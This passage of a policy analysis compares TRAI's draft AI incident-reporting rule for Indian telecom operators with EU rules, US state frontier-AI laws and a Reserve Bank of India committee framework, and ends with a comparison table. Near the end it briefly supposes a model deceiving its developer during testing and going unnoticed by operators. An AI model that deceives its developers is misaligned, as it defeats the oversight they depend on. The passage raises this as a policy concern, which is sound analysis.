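Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day and follows a similar approach. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit could reveal incidents that a developer had failed to recognise or report. TRAI could get some of the same benefit without a new law by using its power to inspect operators' records.

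An operator that only uses AI would normally fall outside all three laws. Jio and Airtel easily exceed the revenue threshold, but the threshold applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. Buying access to one, or adapting it with a modest amount of extra training, does not make an operator a frontier developer. A traffic forecasting model would not count as a frontier model, because it does one specialised job.

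Even if a frontier model had caused the district outage, its developer would probably not have to report it. For the damage to reach a billion dollars, the 400,000 customers would have to lose an average of 2,500 dollars each. Those losses would also have to count as property damage, and the California definition does not cover events such as a faulty setting. Unlike TRAI's draft, the laws are meant to warn a state about rare disasters, not to show a regulator how often AI fails in an ordinary service.

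### The Reserve Bank's proposal for Indian finance

India's financial sector offers a closer model, although it is still largely a proposal. In August 2025, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published a framework for the responsible use of AI in finance. The framework recommends that financial regulators create a dedicated system for reporting AI incidents, and it includes a sample form that records when an incident occurred separately from when it was detected.

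Like TRAI's draft, the committee's plan covers companies that use AI in one regulated sector, calls for them to have board-approved AI policies, and would have them report incidents to the sector's regulator. The committee also wanted banks to keep an inventory of their AI systems, which TRAI's draft is not reported to require.

The main difference is how the regulator would treat a company that reports an incident. The committee recommended a tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage early disclosure. It suggested leniency for a first or isolated failure if the company had the required safeguards, but not for repeated breaches, gross negligence or failure to fix known problems. A similar policy of protecting disclosure and punishing concealment would suit TRAI.

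The committee's principles have so far had more influence than its reporting plan. The national AI governance guidelines adapted their seven sutras from its report, so TRAI's draft, which aims to apply those guidelines to telecom, draws indirectly on the committee's work. But no known Reserve Bank rule makes the AI incident form compulsory. Under rules dating from 2016, banks must report unusual cyber incidents to the Reserve Bank within two to six hours. They would therefore already have to report an attack on an AI system, but might not have to report a lending model that gradually became unfair.

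Even if TRAI and the Reserve Bank both adopted AI reporting rules, neither would get a full account of some failures. If a telecom operator's spam filter blocks a bank's one-time passwords, the bank sees thousands of failed payments but has no AI incident to report, because its own AI systems worked normally. The operator has an incident to report but may not know how many payments failed. The two regulators would need to share reports to see the whole event, which would be easier if their forms used the same names for affected sectors and recorded times in the same way.

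### A duty on the user and a duty on the maker

After a failure, a telecom operator knows which district lost service, how long the outage lasted and which customers complained. The model's maker knows how it trained the model, what changed in the latest version and whether customers elsewhere have had the same trouble. If a rule applies to only one of them, the regulator gets only part of this information unless the other company agrees to supply the rest.

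A rule for companies that use AI in a single sector can set a low threshold for reporting. TRAI understands mobile networks, so it can define a serious failure in terms of lost calls or slow data and compare one operator with another. California has no equivalent measure for a model that people use to write software, answer medical questions and manage warehouses. A law for AI developers has to rely on harms that mean the same in every setting, such as deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so it leaves out nearly all everyday failures.

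A reporting duty for the telecom sector also covers specialised models, which matter most in telecom. Laws on frontier AI would not apply to the handover model near the bypass or to the beamforming model, because neither is general-purpose. If one of these models fails, the operator's report may be the only official record of the failure.

However, a reporting duty on companies that use AI cannot reveal what happens inside the companies that develop it. If a model deceives its developer during testing, no telecom operator will notice, although the same model may later manage faults in an Indian network. TRAI would learn of the deception only if the developer or a foreign regulator published it. Operators could require vendors to tell them about any serious incident involving a model the vendor supplies, including incidents already reported in California or the EU. A vendor might refuse to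 share details, but an operator that knew only that an incident had occurred would still know to watch the model more closely.

A vendor is also better placed to notice failures that occur in small numbers in many places. Suppose version 4.2 of a traffic-management system causes one moderate incident at each of 12 operators in 12 countries. Each operator sees a single minor fault, and under a rule like TRAI's none of them would have to report it. If they all told the vendor, it would see 12 failures with the same cause. The EU requires deployers to inform the provider, but this would help here only if the incidents were serious. With little extra burden, TRAI could go further and have operators inform the vendor of every incident in its system, whatever the severity.

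The two types of duty can conflict when each company expects the other to report. Hindustan Times describes operators as directly answerable for vendors' AI, which suggests that TRAI wants to prevent this conflict. Enforcement is easier with a single responsible company, and choosing the operator suits TRAI's powers, which are strong over Indian operators and weak over foreign software companies. The drawback is that the operator may know the least about the cause. The weakness of the EU's approach is that a provider can report only what its customers tell it.

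No existing rule abroad does what TRAI proposes. The EU's rule for high-risk AI is the closest in subject, but it probably wouldn't cover the district outage. The frontier AI laws set clear deadlines and penalties for large developers, but they apply to other companies and much rarer events. TRAI can borrow procedures from all of them, particularly the EU's reporting deadlines and California's confidentiality rule, but it will have to take its severity criteria from telecom.

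| | TRAI draft | EU rule for high-risk AI | EU rule for large models | US state laws | Reserve Bank committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Telecom operators that use AI | Providers; deployers inform them and can take over the duty | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers; only large ones in New York | Banks and other financial companies |
| Trigger | AI incident that the operator rates critical or high | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | AI incident |
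| Deadline | Not yet set | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; five or 15 days for the types of incident TNW lists from the code | California: 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger; New York: 72 hours | None binding |
| Recipient | TRAI | National market surveillance authority | AI Office | California: Office of Emergency Services; New York: office in the Department of Financial Services | Financial regulators |
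| Contents | Format not yet set | Initial report, then a complete one | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | California: date, description, reasons it qualifies, any internal use | Sample form, with separate times for incident and detection |
| Penalty | None in press accounts | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | California: up to $1 million per violation by a large developer; New York: $1 million, then $3 million | None; leniency for isolated failures |
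| Publication | Not mentioned in press accounts | No general duty to publish reports | No general duty to publish reports | California: anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Not settled |
| Status | Consultation draft | Applies in practice from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | In force since August 2025 | California in force; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Recommendation |
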